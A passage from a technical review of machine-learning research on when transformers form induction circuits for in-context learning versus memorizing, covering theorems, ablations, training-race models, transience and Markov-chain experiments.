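| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.109 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

If the gradient stays 100 times smaller, plain gradient descent with small steps takes 100 times as long to follow the same path. Adam might reduce this delay because it divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent size.

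The formula may also explain why a moderate skew worked best for Chan and colleagues, although it strictly applies only to tokens that are either common or never repeated. Suppose a model has memorized the ten most common of 12,800 characters. If frequency is proportional to 1/rank, the remaining characters still make up about 71% of queries. Their share drops to 6% for 1/rank² and 0.4% for 1/rank³, which leaves almost no queries to train in-context learning.

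The theorem is least informative where the suppression is strongest, because the error term can exceed the small suppression factor. The bound also assumes that the query's usual partner doesn't appear by chance in another pair. Without that assumption, the bound has an extra error of order $n(1-f_r)/|V^c|$, where $n$ is the number of pairs in the context and $|V^c|$ is the number of common tokens. For 4 pairs, 16 common tokens and $f_r=0.01$, this extra error is about 0.25, compared with a suppression factor of 0.01 when $f_v=0$. The actual error may be much smaller than this bound.

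### Why repetition strengthens the signal

A second theorem concerns a pair that occurs $b$ times in a context of $n$ pairs. If $n$ is much larger than $b$, the circuit's average gradient is $b$ times what it would be for a single occurrence, with a relative error of order $b/n$.

Early in training, the second head spreads its attention widely, so each copy of the right pair gets a share of about $1/n$. Every copy pushes the circuit's weights in the same direction by the same amount, while the pushes from unrelated pairs cancel on average. The total push is therefore proportional to the number of copies, $b$. This proportionality fails when the copies make up much of the context. If all four pairs in a context are the same, even unfocused attention retrieves the answer, so training does little to teach the head to match.

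The two factors multiply. In a long context with $f_r=f_v=0.1$, five occurrences of the relevant pair would almost make up for the memorized association, since $5\times0.19=0.95$.

### The training run and its ablations

Musat and colleagues trained a two-layer model on sequences of four pairs and a query, with 16 common and 64 rare tokens. The memorized association emerged before the circuit. A run in which only the four named directions could change developed in much the same way. After training, they removed everything except chosen directions:

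| What remains | Accuracy when the context has the answer | Accuracy on memorized pairs | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 77% | 22% | 1.41 |
| All four directions | 76% | 14% | 1.06 |
| Only the circuit ($\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$) | 75% | 10% | 1.03 |
| Only the association ($\delta$) | 1% | 99% | 4.34 |
| Only $\alpha$ and $\beta$ | 0% | 6% | 4.38 |

Keeping only $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, or only $\beta$ and $\gamma$, also left almost no in-context accuracy. These ablations are good causal evidence that the three directions together do the copying.

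They are much weaker evidence for the suppression theorem. Tokens were rare 90% of the time and common tokens always had their usual partner, so the predicted factor was 0.9, and an effect that small would be hard to see in the single run reported. The association also seems to have been far from saturated by the end of the run. A uniform guess among 80 tokens has a loss of $\ln 80\approx4.38$. If $\delta$ alone had solved the 10% of queries with common tokens, the loss would have fallen to about 3.94, but it was 4.34. A direct test would need to check whether the circuit is delayed by the predicted factor in runs with few rare tokens and a strong association.

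### When three induction circuits compete

In a three-layer transformer with one head per layer, an induction circuit can use layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. To find out what determines which layers it uses, Musat and colleagues trained several thousand models on rare tokens only, updating just the seven directions that make up the three circuits. All started at zero except two matching strengths, $\beta$ and $\beta''$, which they drew at random between 0 and 0.6. The first lets layer 2 match tags from layer 1, and the second lets layer 3 match tags from layer 2.

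A large $\beta''$ tended to favour the circuit in layers 2 and 3, as one would expect. But the circuit in layers 1 and 3 benefited from a larger $\beta$, even though it doesn't use it. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need both strengths to be large, although it uses only $\beta$.

Musat and colleagues suggest that a large $\beta''$ helps the circuit in layers 2 and 3, which holds back the one in layers 1 and 3. The two circuits that start in layer 1 share a previous-token head, and the boundary between them was gradual. Their boundaries with the circuit in layers 2 and 3 were sharp.

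All three circuits carry out the same lookup, so which one forms doesn't affect generalization on this task. The experiment shows that the size of a circuit's own starting weights isn't enough to predict whether it will form.

### What the theory assumes

The theory requires the embeddings of common tokens to be perpendicular to one another and to sum to zero. Nonzero vectors can't satisfy both conditions exactly, but they can come close. For example, 16 equally spaced vectors that sum to zero have a cosine similarity of −1/15 with one another.

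A stronger assumption is that each head's OV matrix is fixed and writes into its own separate part of the residual stream. With $H$ heads in each of $K$ layers, this multiplies the required width by $(1+H)^K$. The factor is 4 for the two-layer model, but about 23 trillion for 12 layers of 12 heads. In real transformers, heads share parts of the residual stream and their OV matrices are learned. Musat and colleagues only sketch how the proof might extend to that case.

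They also argue that feed-forward layers fit into the theory, but that argument appears to have a gap. It requires that rotating the position vectors rotate the output of the layer's nonlinear function in the same way, even though the function is applied to each coordinate separately. Common functions don't meet this requirement. For example, ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, leaves $(1,0)$ unchanged but turns its half-turn rotation, $(-1,0)$, into $(0,0)$ instead of leaving it at $(-1,0)$. The gap matters for the competition with memorization because the feed-forward layer held the bigram table in the Shakespeare task.

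In Musat and colleagues' setup, the offsets between pairs are random, so position gives no information about where the right pair is in the context. This rules out positional shortcuts as alternatives to the induction circuit.

The symmetry argument shows that training stays in the 28-dimensional set if it starts there. Weights that all start at zero are in the set, but ordinary random weights aren't. There is no proof that training moves random weights towards the set, though experiments suggest it may well do so in small models. The weights became more aligned with the set in the experiments here. The earlier paper *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* also describes a standard two-layer attention-only transformer that started from random weights. After training, each of its matrices was dominated by one diagonal pattern of the kind the theory predicts, with some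 noise.

### Repetition and rarity in language models

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, tested how repetition in ordinary text affects induction heads. They trained two-layer models on a billion tokens each and varied the share of passages that contained a repeated bigram. When only 30% did, no induction heads formed. Above that, more repetition made the heads develop faster and end up stronger, but didn't significantly change when they began to form. If the gradient is proportional to repetition, more repetition should also make the heads begin forming earlier. The correlation between repetition and start time was in that direction (−0.64), so a larger experiment might detect an effect.

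In further experiments, whether induction heads formed depended strongly on how often bigrams repeated and how reliably each token was followed by the same one. The shape of the token frequency distribution seemed to matter only in borderline cases. Rare tokens may therefore help mainly when they also recur within a passage.

A circuit that forms with the help of rare tokens may still copy them poorly. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Niu and colleagues (2025) found that induction heads copy rare tokens less well, although the copying rule is the same for every token. Weight decay could be one cause, since it disproportionately affects infrequent tokens and can make the embeddings of absent tokens nearly identical. This problem can't arise in the theory of Musat and colleagues, because its rare tokens get fresh embeddings in every sequence.

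## Is the winner set by learning speed or by memory capacity?

Varied training data can push a model towards a general rule. Song and colleagues' copying model, for example, needed about 740 different patterns to learn one. The training loss alone doesn't explain this, because however many patterns or tasks the training data contain, a model that has memorized them all does at least as well on those data as one that follows a general rule. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, showed how puzzling this is, using a task for which the memorizing solution and the general one both have exact formulas.

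Raventós and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on sequences that are each a small regression problem. A sequence lists up to 16 points, each a vector $x$ of 8 random numbers, with targets $y = w^\top x + \text{noise}$. The model must predict each target from the points before it. The hidden vector $w$ defines the task and stays the same throughout a sequence. They drew $M$ such vectors once and trained only on those tasks, with fresh points and noise in every sequence. An induction circuit can't solve these problems because they require calculation as well as lookup, but the model can still either memorize the tasks or use the context.

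For the training tasks, the best estimate of $w$ is a weighted average of the $M$ known vectors,

$$\hat w = \frac{\sum_i e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}\, w_i}{\sum_i e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}} ,$$

where $E_i$ is the total squared error of $w_i$ on the points so far and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. For arbitrary tasks, the best method is ridge regression, which fits $w$ to the points in the context and pulls the estimate slightly towards zero. It needs no list of known tasks.

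With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer matched the memorizing formula and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, training on more sequences per task made the model less like ridge regression. Above it, the extra training brought the model closer to ridge regression, even though the memorizing formula would have given a lower training loss.

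### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is limited capacity, but the evidence for it is mixed. On this account, a network can store only so many vectors, and beyond that number a general rule is the best it can do. A smaller four-layer model did have a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and making it wider or deeper raised the threshold. But widening the eight-layer model did not raise its threshold. If a network simply stored its tasks imprecisely, it should behave like the memorizing formula with each known vector blurred into a cloud. The transformer did better than this blurred formula on new tasks, even when Raventós and colleagues chose the amount of blur that worked best for those tasks.

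Learning speed could also decide the winner. A network may have room for every task and still not memorize them, because the general solution forms first and leaves little error to drive memorization. Below the threshold, the four-layer model first approached ridge regression and later turned towards memorization. The number of training steps before this turn grew with the number of tasks $M$, in proportion to $M^{0.47}$, up to about 1,024 tasks. With more tasks than that, the model was still approaching ridge regression after 2 million steps, although the trend predicts a much earlier turn. Raventós and colleagues take this break in the trend as a sign that learning differs above the threshold and is not just slower.

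Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, propose that training trades loss against complexity. They describe a model's predictions as a weighted mixture of the memorizing and the general solution. After $n$ training steps, the weights satisfy

$$\log\frac{P(\text{memorizing})}{P(\text{general})}=\gamma\, n^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\Delta C ,$$

where $\Delta L$ is the memorizing solution's advantage in training loss and $\Delta C$ is its additional complexity. To estimate complexity, Wurgaft and colleagues compress the code and data that each solution needs and raise the compressed size to a power $\beta$. The general solution needs no list of tasks, so it usually has the advantage early on. The memorizing solution overtakes it after

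$$n^*=\left(\frac{\Delta C}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

steps. More tasks make the list longer and the two solutions' predictions more alike, so $\Delta C$ grows while $\Delta L$ shrinks. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the ratio of the two would make $n^*$ four times as long.

The formula fits well. Wurgaft and colleagues trained transformers on regression, classifying items, and estimating the mix of balls in an urn. They fitted $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for 72 combinations of task and settings, each with 11 training runs. For regression, the fitted formula explained an average of 97% of the variance in the transformers' predictions.

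The fitted model is less informative about causes. When wider feed-forward layers memorized more, the fitted $\beta$ fell, which amounts to a smaller penalty on complexity. Either greater capacity or faster memorization would explain this. In three of the classification settings, the researchers also had to multiply the code size of the general solution by five to get a good fit.

Wurgaft and colleagues dispute that memorization stops above the threshold. In their regression runs, models trained on many tasks kept approaching both solutions, but approached the memorizing one faster, so the threshold might only be the point where memorization takes too long to observe. However, their examples use 256 and 512 tasks. Raventós and colleagues also found that further training favours memorization with about that many tasks, although their noise and context length were different. They trained their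 four-layer model four times as long, and its threshold did not move. Neither experiment shows what would happen above 16,384 tasks with much more training.

*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) derives the order of learning for the urn task without fitting any parameters. The paper describes the task as reading documents on $D$ topics. Each topic is a fixed set of word frequencies over a vocabulary of $V$ words, and each document has $T$ words drawn from one topic. A model can store the frequencies for every topic, or estimate the current topic's frequencies from the document by counting words and adding one to each count.

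Storing the topics means estimating about $DV$ numbers, which takes more than about $DV/T$ documents. The counting rule belongs to a family of linear rules with $V^2$ parameters. It becomes useful after about

$$\frac{V^2}{2TG}$$

documents, where $G$ is the loss it saves compared with treating all words as equally likely. This number doesn't depend on how many topics there are. For 32 words, 512 topics and documents of 128 words, the formulas give about 17 documents for the counting rule and 128 for the stored topics. One-layer transformers followed both formulas as the researchers varied the sizes. Here the general solution comes first because it needs less data, and no limit on memory is involved.

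### A race inside one model

In *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) build a model for which the learning-speed and memory-capacity explanations predict different results. Before training, they generate $K$ items, which are random 63-dimensional vectors, and give each a permanent label of $+1$ or $-1$. Each sequence shows $N$ labelled items, usually 100, and then repeats one of them without its label. The model can predict the missing label by finding the item in the context and copying its label, or by memorizing all $K$ labels.

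As in Deng and colleagues' task, each item shares a token with its label, so one attention layer is enough. The theory therefore can't cover how two layers learn jointly.

The full transformer has an attention layer followed by a three-layer feed-forward network. In the simplified version, the feed-forward network receives only the last item, $x_q$, and produces a logit $\phi$. The attention part has two trainable strengths. The strength $b$ determines how sharply the head attends to similar items, and $w$ determines how much the labels it finds affect the output:

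$$z=w\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{e^{b\,x_j^\top x_q}}{\sum_k e^{b\,x_k^\top x_q}}\;\ell_j ,$$

where $\ell_j$ is the label of item $j$. The model adds the two logits and gives the label $+1$ a probability of $S(\phi+z)$, with $S(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$.

### How memorization slows the attention part

For an item whose label is $+1$, the loss is $-\log S(\phi+z)$, and its derivative with respect to $z$ is $-S(-\phi-z)$, which is minus the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. (The other case is symmetric.) While $z$ is small, this probability is nearly $S(-\phi)$, the error of the memorizing network alone. Let $c_1$ be the average of this error over the training items. It starts at one half and approaches zero as the network memorizes the labels. Every gradient for $b$ and $w$ contains this error as a factor, so the gradients shrink with it.

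The gradients also depend on how much the attention reveals about the answer. The items are nearly perpendicular, so the query's copy receives a share of about $e^b/N$ of the attention at the start. The other labels cancel on average, but their chance fluctuations add noise, which costs more as $w$ grows. To leading order, the average loss is

$$\mathcal L\approx \mathcal L_{\text{mem}}-\frac{c_1}{N}\Big(w\,e^{b}-\frac{c_2w^2}{2}\Big),$$

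where $\mathcal L_{\text{mem}}$ is the loss of the memorizing network alone and $c_2$ is a number between 0 and 1 that also depends on that network. Gradient descent then gives

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\frac{c_1}{N}\big(e^{b}-c_2w\big),\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=\frac{c_1}{N}\,w\,e^{b}.$$

Both rates are proportional to $c_1$. If the network memorizes every label before $b$ and $w$ have grown, the attention part stops learning. Early in training, the attention part contributes too little to slow memorization in return.

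### The time to learn the in-context solution

Suppose training starts from $w=0$ and a small value $b_0$. While $w$ is small, the term $c_2w$ hardly matters. Dividing the first equation by the second gives $dw/db=1/w$, so $w=\sqrt{2(b-b_0)}$. The second equation becomes

$$\frac{db}{dt}=\frac{c_1}{N}\sqrt{2(b-b_0)}\;e^{b}.$$

A larger $b$ makes $b$ grow faster, which produces a long plateau followed by a sudden rise. Integrating from $b_0$ to infinity gives the time $t$ of that rise:

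$$2\int_0^{t}c_1(t')\,dt'=\sqrt{2\pi}\,N e^{-b_0}.$$

With an unlimited supply of items, the network can't memorize anything, $c_1$ stays at one half, and the left side is simply $t$. The attention part then needs a time of

$$t_{\text{ICL}}=\sqrt{2\pi}\,N e^{-b_0}\approx 2.5\,N e^{-b_0},$$

in units proportional to training steps. Doubling the context length doubles this time, because the copy starts with half as much attention.

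For starting values $b_0$ between $-0.2$ and $0.2$, the slowest run takes 1.5 times as long as the fastest. When $b_0$ is strongly negative, the time grows as $Ne^{-2b_0}$, so lowering $b_0$ by one makes it about 7.4 times as long. Because of this sensitivity, a few runs should take much longer than the rest, as Nguyen and Reddy observed in the full transformer.

### Where the threshold comes from

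With a limited number of items, memorization keeps lowering $c_1$, and the integral may never reach the required value. Let

$$I_K=2\int_0^\infty c_1(t)\,dt .$$

$I_K$ is the total training signal, expressed as a time, available to the attention part before the other network has memorized everything. The in-context solution forms only if $t_{\text{ICL}}<I_K$.

The inequality distinguishes capacity from speed. If the network is too small to memorize all the labels, $c_1$ never reaches zero, $I_K$ is infinite, and the in-context solution eventually forms. If the network can memorize them all and does so fast enough to make $I_K$ finite, the outcome depends on which of the two times is shorter.

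Nguyen and Reddy trained the feed-forward network alone to find out which case applied. It memorized up to 10,000 items almost perfectly, so capacity was not the constraint. Between 500 and 50,000 items, $I_K$ was finite and grew roughly as $K^{0.7}$. At the threshold $K^*$, the two times are equal. Since one grows as $K^{0.7}$ and the other as $N$,

$$(K^*)^{0.7}\propto N\quad\Longrightarrow\quad K^*\propto N^{1/0.7}\approx N^{1.43}.$$

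Doubling the context length should therefore multiply the threshold by $2^{1.43}$, or about 2.7.

In the full transformer, Nguyen and Reddy found a threshold near 10,000 items for $N=100$. When they varied $N$, the threshold grew as $N^{1.41}$. This is strong evidence for the race, because the predicted exponent came from a separate network that only memorized. The theory doesn't predict the threshold of 10,000, since it doesn't specify the constant of proportionality.

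### Runs near the threshold

The theory also predicts that runs near the threshold will split into those that form the in-context solution early and those that never form it. Suppose, for example, that $c_1=\frac12e^{-t/\tau}$, which makes $I_K=\tau$. The in-context solution then forms at time $-\tau\ln(1-t_{\text{ICL}}/\tau)$. A run with $t_{\text{ICL}}=0.5\tau$ reaches it at $0.7\tau$, one with $0.99\tau$ reaches it at $4.6\tau$, and one with $1.01\tau$ never reaches it. Late successes should be rare, because they require a starting value in a very narrow range.

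Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 models that differed only in their random seeds, with the number of items close to the threshold. At 9,666 items, most models either learned the in-context solution fairly early or did not learn it within about 450,000 iterations.

Another test gave every sequence exactly $N/2$ labels of each kind. The other labels in the context are then slightly more likely to differ from the query's label than to match it, and the term that favours attention changes from $we^b$ to $w(e^b-1)$. This term is positive when $b$ and $w$ have the same sign. When both are negative, the head attends to everything except the copy and reverses the labels it finds, which is a poor solution. Both derivatives are zero at $b=w=0$, so the starting values determine which solution the model moves toward.

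As predicted, many more runs failed with balanced labels, and the threshold was much higher, though the network and its capacity were the same as before. Reddy's earlier model had similar trouble when every sequence contained all the labels.

### Why the in-context solution can fade

Once the attention part has formed, the average training loss is about $c_3e^{-w}$, where $c_3$ is the average of $e^{-\phi}$ over items with label $+1$. The factor $e^{-w}$ also shrinks the gradient of the memorizing network, so memorization becomes very slow but doesn't stop.

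Without weight decay, $w$ keeps growing and the in-context solution lasts. If weight decay adds $\lambda w^2/2$ to the loss, $w$ settles where

$$w\,e^{w}=\frac{c_3}{\lambda}.$$

As the network slowly memorizes the labels, $c_3$ falls and takes $w$ down with it. For $\lambda=0.001$, the equation gives:

| Remaining error $c_3$ | Attention strength $w$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 |
| 0.1 | 3.4 |
| 0.01 | 1.7 |
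| 0.001 | 0.57 |
| 0.0001 | 0.09 |

In this model, the in-context solution fades because weight decay removes a part that is no longer needed. The full transformer lost its in-context accuracy when the attention layer had much stronger weight decay than the feed-forward network.

Runs that later lost the in-context solution also provided a test of the assumption that the two logits add. The loss on a new item that appears in the context is about $e^{-w}$. If the query is a familiar item that is missing from the context, the head attends to some other item, whose label is wrong half the time, so the average loss is about $w/2$. The second loss should therefore be $-\frac12$ times the logarithm of the first, and the transformer's losses followed this relation closely.

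In the regression experiment, the race can explain why ridge regression comes first, but not why further training above the threshold made the model more like it. The memorizing formula always has a lower training loss than ridge regression, and this gap keeps pushing the model towards memorization. In the labelling task, by contrast, a large $w$ brings the training loss close to zero, so memorizing as well would barely reduce it.

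### A solvable model without a race

Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, study regression without noise, using one attention layer that omits the softmax. For points with $d$ coordinates, the prediction on training prompt $\mu$ is $\hat y_\mu=s_\mu^\top\theta$. The vector $s_\mu$ depends only on the prompt, and $\theta$ contains the $d(d+1)$ weights that matter. Because the prediction is linear in the weights, the equations of gradient descent have an exact solution. Along each principal direction $i$ of the loss surface,

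$$\theta_i(t)=\theta_i^*+\big(\theta_i(0)-\theta_i^*\big)e^{-h_it},$$

where $\theta_i^*$ is the final value and $h_i$ is the curvature of the loss in that direction.

The model trains repeatedly on the same $P$ prompts, each with its own task. These prompts can determine at most $P$ directions in weight space. If there are fewer prompts than weights and no weight decay, the loss has zero curvature in the remaining directions, and the model can fit every prompt exactly without learning the general rule. For $d=10$, the model has 110 weights. With 10 prompts and slight weight decay, the training error fell almost to zero while the test error rose, but with 100 prompts the test error fell throughout training.

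This result is closer to the capacity explanation, since the outcome depends on the number of prompts relative to the number of weights. The same weights memorize and generalize, so there is no second circuit that could win by forming earlier. But Bai and Huang's model memorizes individual prompts. Nguyen and Reddy's and Raventós and colleagues' models see new sequences at every step, so they can memorize only the items or tasks used to generate them. A layer without softmax also can't reproduce the memorizing formula for regression, which weights the known tasks exponentially. The model shows that a switch from memorizing to generalizing can occur without a race between circuits as the data become more varied, so observing the switch isn't enough to identify its cause.

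A more direct test is to change how fast one circuit is learned without changing the architecture. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* reports that slowing the learning of the induction circuit in two-layer transformers raised the threshold for generalization, although a second, higher threshold seems to depend on capacity.

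## Does the induction circuit survive if training continues?

An induction circuit can form during training and later disappear, even while the training loss keeps falling. This is called transience. Chan and colleagues had seen it in their experiments with handwritten characters, but only when some training contexts lacked the answer. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Singh, Chan and colleagues put the answer in every context and trained for up to 50 million steps instead of 500,000.

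The sequences were otherwise like those of Chan and colleagues, so a model could copy a character's label from the context or memorize it. To test for copying, the researchers labeled two classes 0 and 1 at random. A 12-layer transformer got better at this test and then worse, while its recall of memorized labels slowly improved. Copying solves every training sequence, so the model did not need to change in this way to fit the data. The tests measured only the model's answers, so they did not show what had happened to the circuit inside.

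### What replaces the circuit

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in a two-layer attention-only transformer small enough to analyze component by component. Each input sequence had two labeled characters and a query, drawn from 12,800 classes.

The final model had learned to search the context for a label that belonged with the query, rather than simply memorizing the labels. When the right label was missing from the context, the model produced it only 0.08% of the time. When the label was there, even beside the wrong character, the model ranked it above the other label 98.7% of the time.

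Suppose character X had label 24 in training and Y had label 25. If the context pairs X with 25 and Y with 24, then for a query of X the induction circuit outputs 25 and the label search outputs 24. On such sequences, the model at first gave the induction circuit's answer and later the label search's. Both mechanisms were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences.

The two strategies use the same second-layer heads, which attend to a label and copy it, but they differ in the first layer. At first, each label's position attends to the character before it, as the induction circuit requires. Later, it attends to itself, and the second layer matches the query with the label directly.

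Swapping layers between checkpoints supports this account. Replacing the second layer of earlier checkpoints with the one from the end of training changed their behavior little, even during the period when the induction circuit dominated. When the first layer and the embeddings were fixed at one checkpoint, the model's behavior stopped changing.

### The competing strategy also helps the circuit form

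It is odd that the induction circuit forms at all, since the label search eventually replaces it. To find out why it forms, Singh and colleagues shuffled the labels in every sequence, which makes the label search useless. Training then stalled on a long plateau. The circuit had formed much faster with fixed labels, even though the label search could also solve the task.

The shared second layer explains this. When the researchers supplied the second layer from the end of the normal run, the model quickly learned the shuffled task. That layer might have kept traces of the earlier induction circuit, so they also tried second layers from a model trained only on data that the circuit can't solve. Layers taken after about 10 to 32 million sequences still allowed the circuit to form. Earlier ones had learned too little, and later ones were probably too specialized. If the label search had fully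 formed before normal training began, the circuit never appeared.

This seems to conflict with Musat and colleagues' calculation, in which a memorized association weakens the circuit's training signal. But that association is stored in the output matrix and depends only on the current token, so learning it doesn't build anything the circuit could use.

A toy model shows how the help and the competition can produce transience. It trains four vectors on the loss

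$$\big(\|a^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^*-a\otimes b\otimes c\|^2+\mu\big)\,\|d^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^*-d\otimes b\otimes c\|^2+\alpha\,\|a\otimes d\|^2 ,$$

where starred vectors are the targets. The vectors $a$ and $d$ stand for the first layer's two roles, and $b$ and $c$ for the shared second layer. The last term penalizes having both roles at once. Since $d$ has 160 entries and $a$ only 20, $a$ is learned sooner. But if $\mu>0$, only the solution with $d$ brings the loss to zero, so $a$ grows first and then shrinks away. If $\mu=0$, both solutions are equally good and the faster one stays.

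The toy model suggests that an induction circuit should last if it does as well on the training data as its competitor. In the character task, the circuit was at a disadvantage because the context showed a different drawing of the query's character, so the match was imperfect. When Singh and colleagues put the identical drawing in the context, in-context learning persisted in the small model. It also showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer model, although in-context learning had not fully disappeared in that model's normal run either.

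### Four ways to predict a Markov chain

Markov chains allow a more exact comparison because each strategy has a formula. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of random chains with ten tokens. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) used the same task in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. The model can memorize the chains in this task, whereas in the convergence proofs for Markov chains, every sequence could come from a new chain.

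| | From single-token frequencies | From pair frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| **Generalizing** | Predict each token as often as it has occurred in the context | Predict each token as often as it has followed the current token |
| **Memorizing** | Recognize the chain by its token frequencies, then use its stored probabilities | Recognize the chain by its pairs, then use its stored probabilities |

An induction circuit carries out the generalizing strategy for pairs. If the current token has occurred $n$ times before and $m$ of those occurrences were followed by token $j$, the best estimate for a new random chain is

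$$P(j)=\frac{m+1}{n+10}.$$

The memorizing strategies instead average the stored probabilities of all $K$ training chains, weighting each chain by how likely it was to produce the context.

Memorizing works better than counting pairs on the training chains. In a sequence of 256 tokens, each of the ten distinct tokens occurs about 26 times, so estimating a probability of 0.1 by counting gives a standard error of about 0.06. A model that has recognized the chain can use the exact value. With 128 chains, counting becomes about as good as memorizing only when sequences reach about 10,000 tokens.

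Park and colleagues described each model's predictions as a weighted mixture of the four strategies, and the fit was almost perfect. With 64 chains, pair counting replaced single-token counting, but after about 1,000 steps memorizing slowly replaced pair counting. The weights, fitted only on familiar chains, also predicted how performance on new chains first improved and then got worse. The researchers think pair counting was temporary because memorizing has a lower training loss.

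### A circuit that recognizes the chain

A mixture describes only a model's outputs. Gibson, Cui and Reddy traced the connections inside two-layer transformers by replacing each connection's signal with its average to see which mattered.

Both pair strategies start with a previous-token head. In the memorizing circuit, however, the second layer doesn't look for matches but attends to the whole context about evenly. The first feed-forward layer turns each pair of neighboring tokens into a vector $\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i)$, the second attention layer averages these vectors, and the second feed-forward layer makes the prediction:

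$$\varphi_n=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i),\qquad \hat\pi_n=\psi(s_n,\varphi_n).$$

The average $\varphi_n$ identifies the chain, and $\psi$ looks up what follows the current token $s_n$ in that chain.

Attention alone can't do this. The repeating sequences ABAB… and AABB… contain A and B equally often, so if each pair's vector were the sum of one vector for its first token and one for its second, both sequences would have the same average. The model needs the feed-forward layer to give the pair AA a vector that isn't such a sum.

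The researchers tested the role of $\varphi_n$ by copying it from a sequence generated by one chain into a model processing a sequence from another. The model then made its prediction by applying the first chain's probabilities to the current token of the second sequence.

When memorizing replaces the induction circuit in this task, the previous-token head stays and the second layer changes, because the model still needs pairs of tokens to recognize a chain. In the character task, the first layer changed and the second stayed, because the model could match a query to a label without using the character beside that label. A high previous-token score therefore doesn't show that an induction circuit has survived.

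Good predictions on new chains don't prove that the induction circuit is present either. The averaging circuit can also generalize, without any induction head, if it trains on enough chains and its average has at least about 100 dimensions, one for each possible pair. The average can then encode the pair frequencies.

### A race near 94 chains

Early in training, all of Gibson, Cui and Reddy's models predict from single-token frequencies. Edelman and colleagues had seen the same stage in models trained on a new chain in every sequence. Their models learned to count pairs sooner when the training data made single-token frequencies useless, so learning the simpler solution first probably delays the induction circuit.

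With fewer than about 94 chains, the model next learns to memorize, first from single tokens and gradually from pairs, and the induction circuit never forms. With more than that, the circuit forms abruptly, after a time that doesn't depend on the number of chains. Memorizing takes longer with more chains, so with enough of them the circuit forms first.

A simple model of the competition treats the prediction as a mixture of two circuits' predictions,

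$$\hat\pi=\vartheta\,\hat\pi_a+(1-\vartheta)\,\hat\pi_b .$$

Training raises $\vartheta$ when circuit $a$ gives the right token a higher probability than circuit $b$ does. The gradient reaching $a$ is proportional to $\vartheta$, and the gradient reaching $b$ is proportional to $1-\vartheta$. A small early lead therefore grows and deprives the other circuit of its training signal, even if it would have been better in the end.

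The researchers tested this by changing how fast the network learned one circuit at a time. First they reduced the gradient to the first layer's previous-token attention to a tenth of its normal size, which slows learning of the induction circuit without changing what the network can compute. The threshold roughly doubled. Then they sped up memorizing by giving the second feed-forward layer a learned vector for the true chain, and the threshold rose about tenfold. In separate checks, each change affected the learning speed of its target circuit and had little effect on the other.

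The first test is cleaner because telling the model which chain it is reading also improves the predictions that memorizing can eventually reach. Single-token frequencies often can't distinguish between many chains. The tenfold rise may therefore not be due to speed alone.

Of 64 models that started from different random weights and trained on 94 chains, some formed the circuit early and the rest had not formed it after 50,000 steps.

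### Why the circuit forms abruptly

To study how the circuit forms without memorization, Gibson, Cui and Reddy reduced the transformer to a few parameters and trained it on an unlimited supply of chains. The two most important parameters are the strength $\delta$ of attention to the previous token and the strength $\beta$ of the match between the current token and the tags. Both start at zero.

The circuit's main contribution to the loss is proportional to $\beta\delta$, so its gradient is zero when both strengths are zero. It also doesn't favor both strengths being positive over both being negative. Two small regularities in the data move the strengths away from zero and determine their signs.

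- In a random chain, the next token is slightly more likely than usual to be the one that came just before the current token. Attending to the previous token therefore helps a little by itself. This push on $\delta$ is proportional to $1/N$ for sequences of length $N$. It comes mainly through a path that outputs the attended token directly, which the finished circuit doesn't use.
- Consider a token that often follows the current one. Wherever it occurs, the tokens up to that point contain the current token slightly more often than usual. The untrained first head averages all of them, so even this blurred tag makes matching useful. The excess at position $i$ is about $1/i$, and adding it up over the sequence gives a push on $\beta$ proportional to $(\log N)/N$.

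Both strengths grow slowly and steadily while the loss barely changes. Once they are large enough, softmax makes attention increase exponentially with them, and the loss drops suddenly.

Removing the first regularity confirmed part of this explanation. When the researchers redrew the second-to-last token at random, $\delta$ grew with the square of training time rather than linearly, as the theory predicts when only $\beta$ contributes to its growth.

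Since $\beta$ grows faster, it sets the time until the drop:

$$\tau\propto\frac{N}{\log N}\quad\text{(loss on the last token only)},\qquad \tau\propto\frac{N}{(\log N)^2}\quad\text{(loss on every token)}.$$

Increasing the length from 256 to 1,024 tokens should make the circuit take 3.2 times as long to form in the first case and 2.6 times in the second. Larger networks with learned embeddings followed both formulas when they used plain gradient descent and relative position biases. But with AdamW and a loss on every token, the time hardly depended on length, probably because AdamW rescales small gradients. The formulas also failed with rotary encoding. The transformers in the threshold experiments used both AdamW and rotary encoding, so the theory explains why a circuit can form suddenly but doesn't predict when it formed in those models.

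### A capacity limit near 7,000 chains

Winning the race doesn't make the circuit permanent. Above 94 chains, memorizing still has a lower training loss, and the model eventually moves towards it. Gibson, Cui and Reddy measured the delay from the circuit's formation until the training loss fell below what pair counting can achieve. Apart from an offset, the delay grew as

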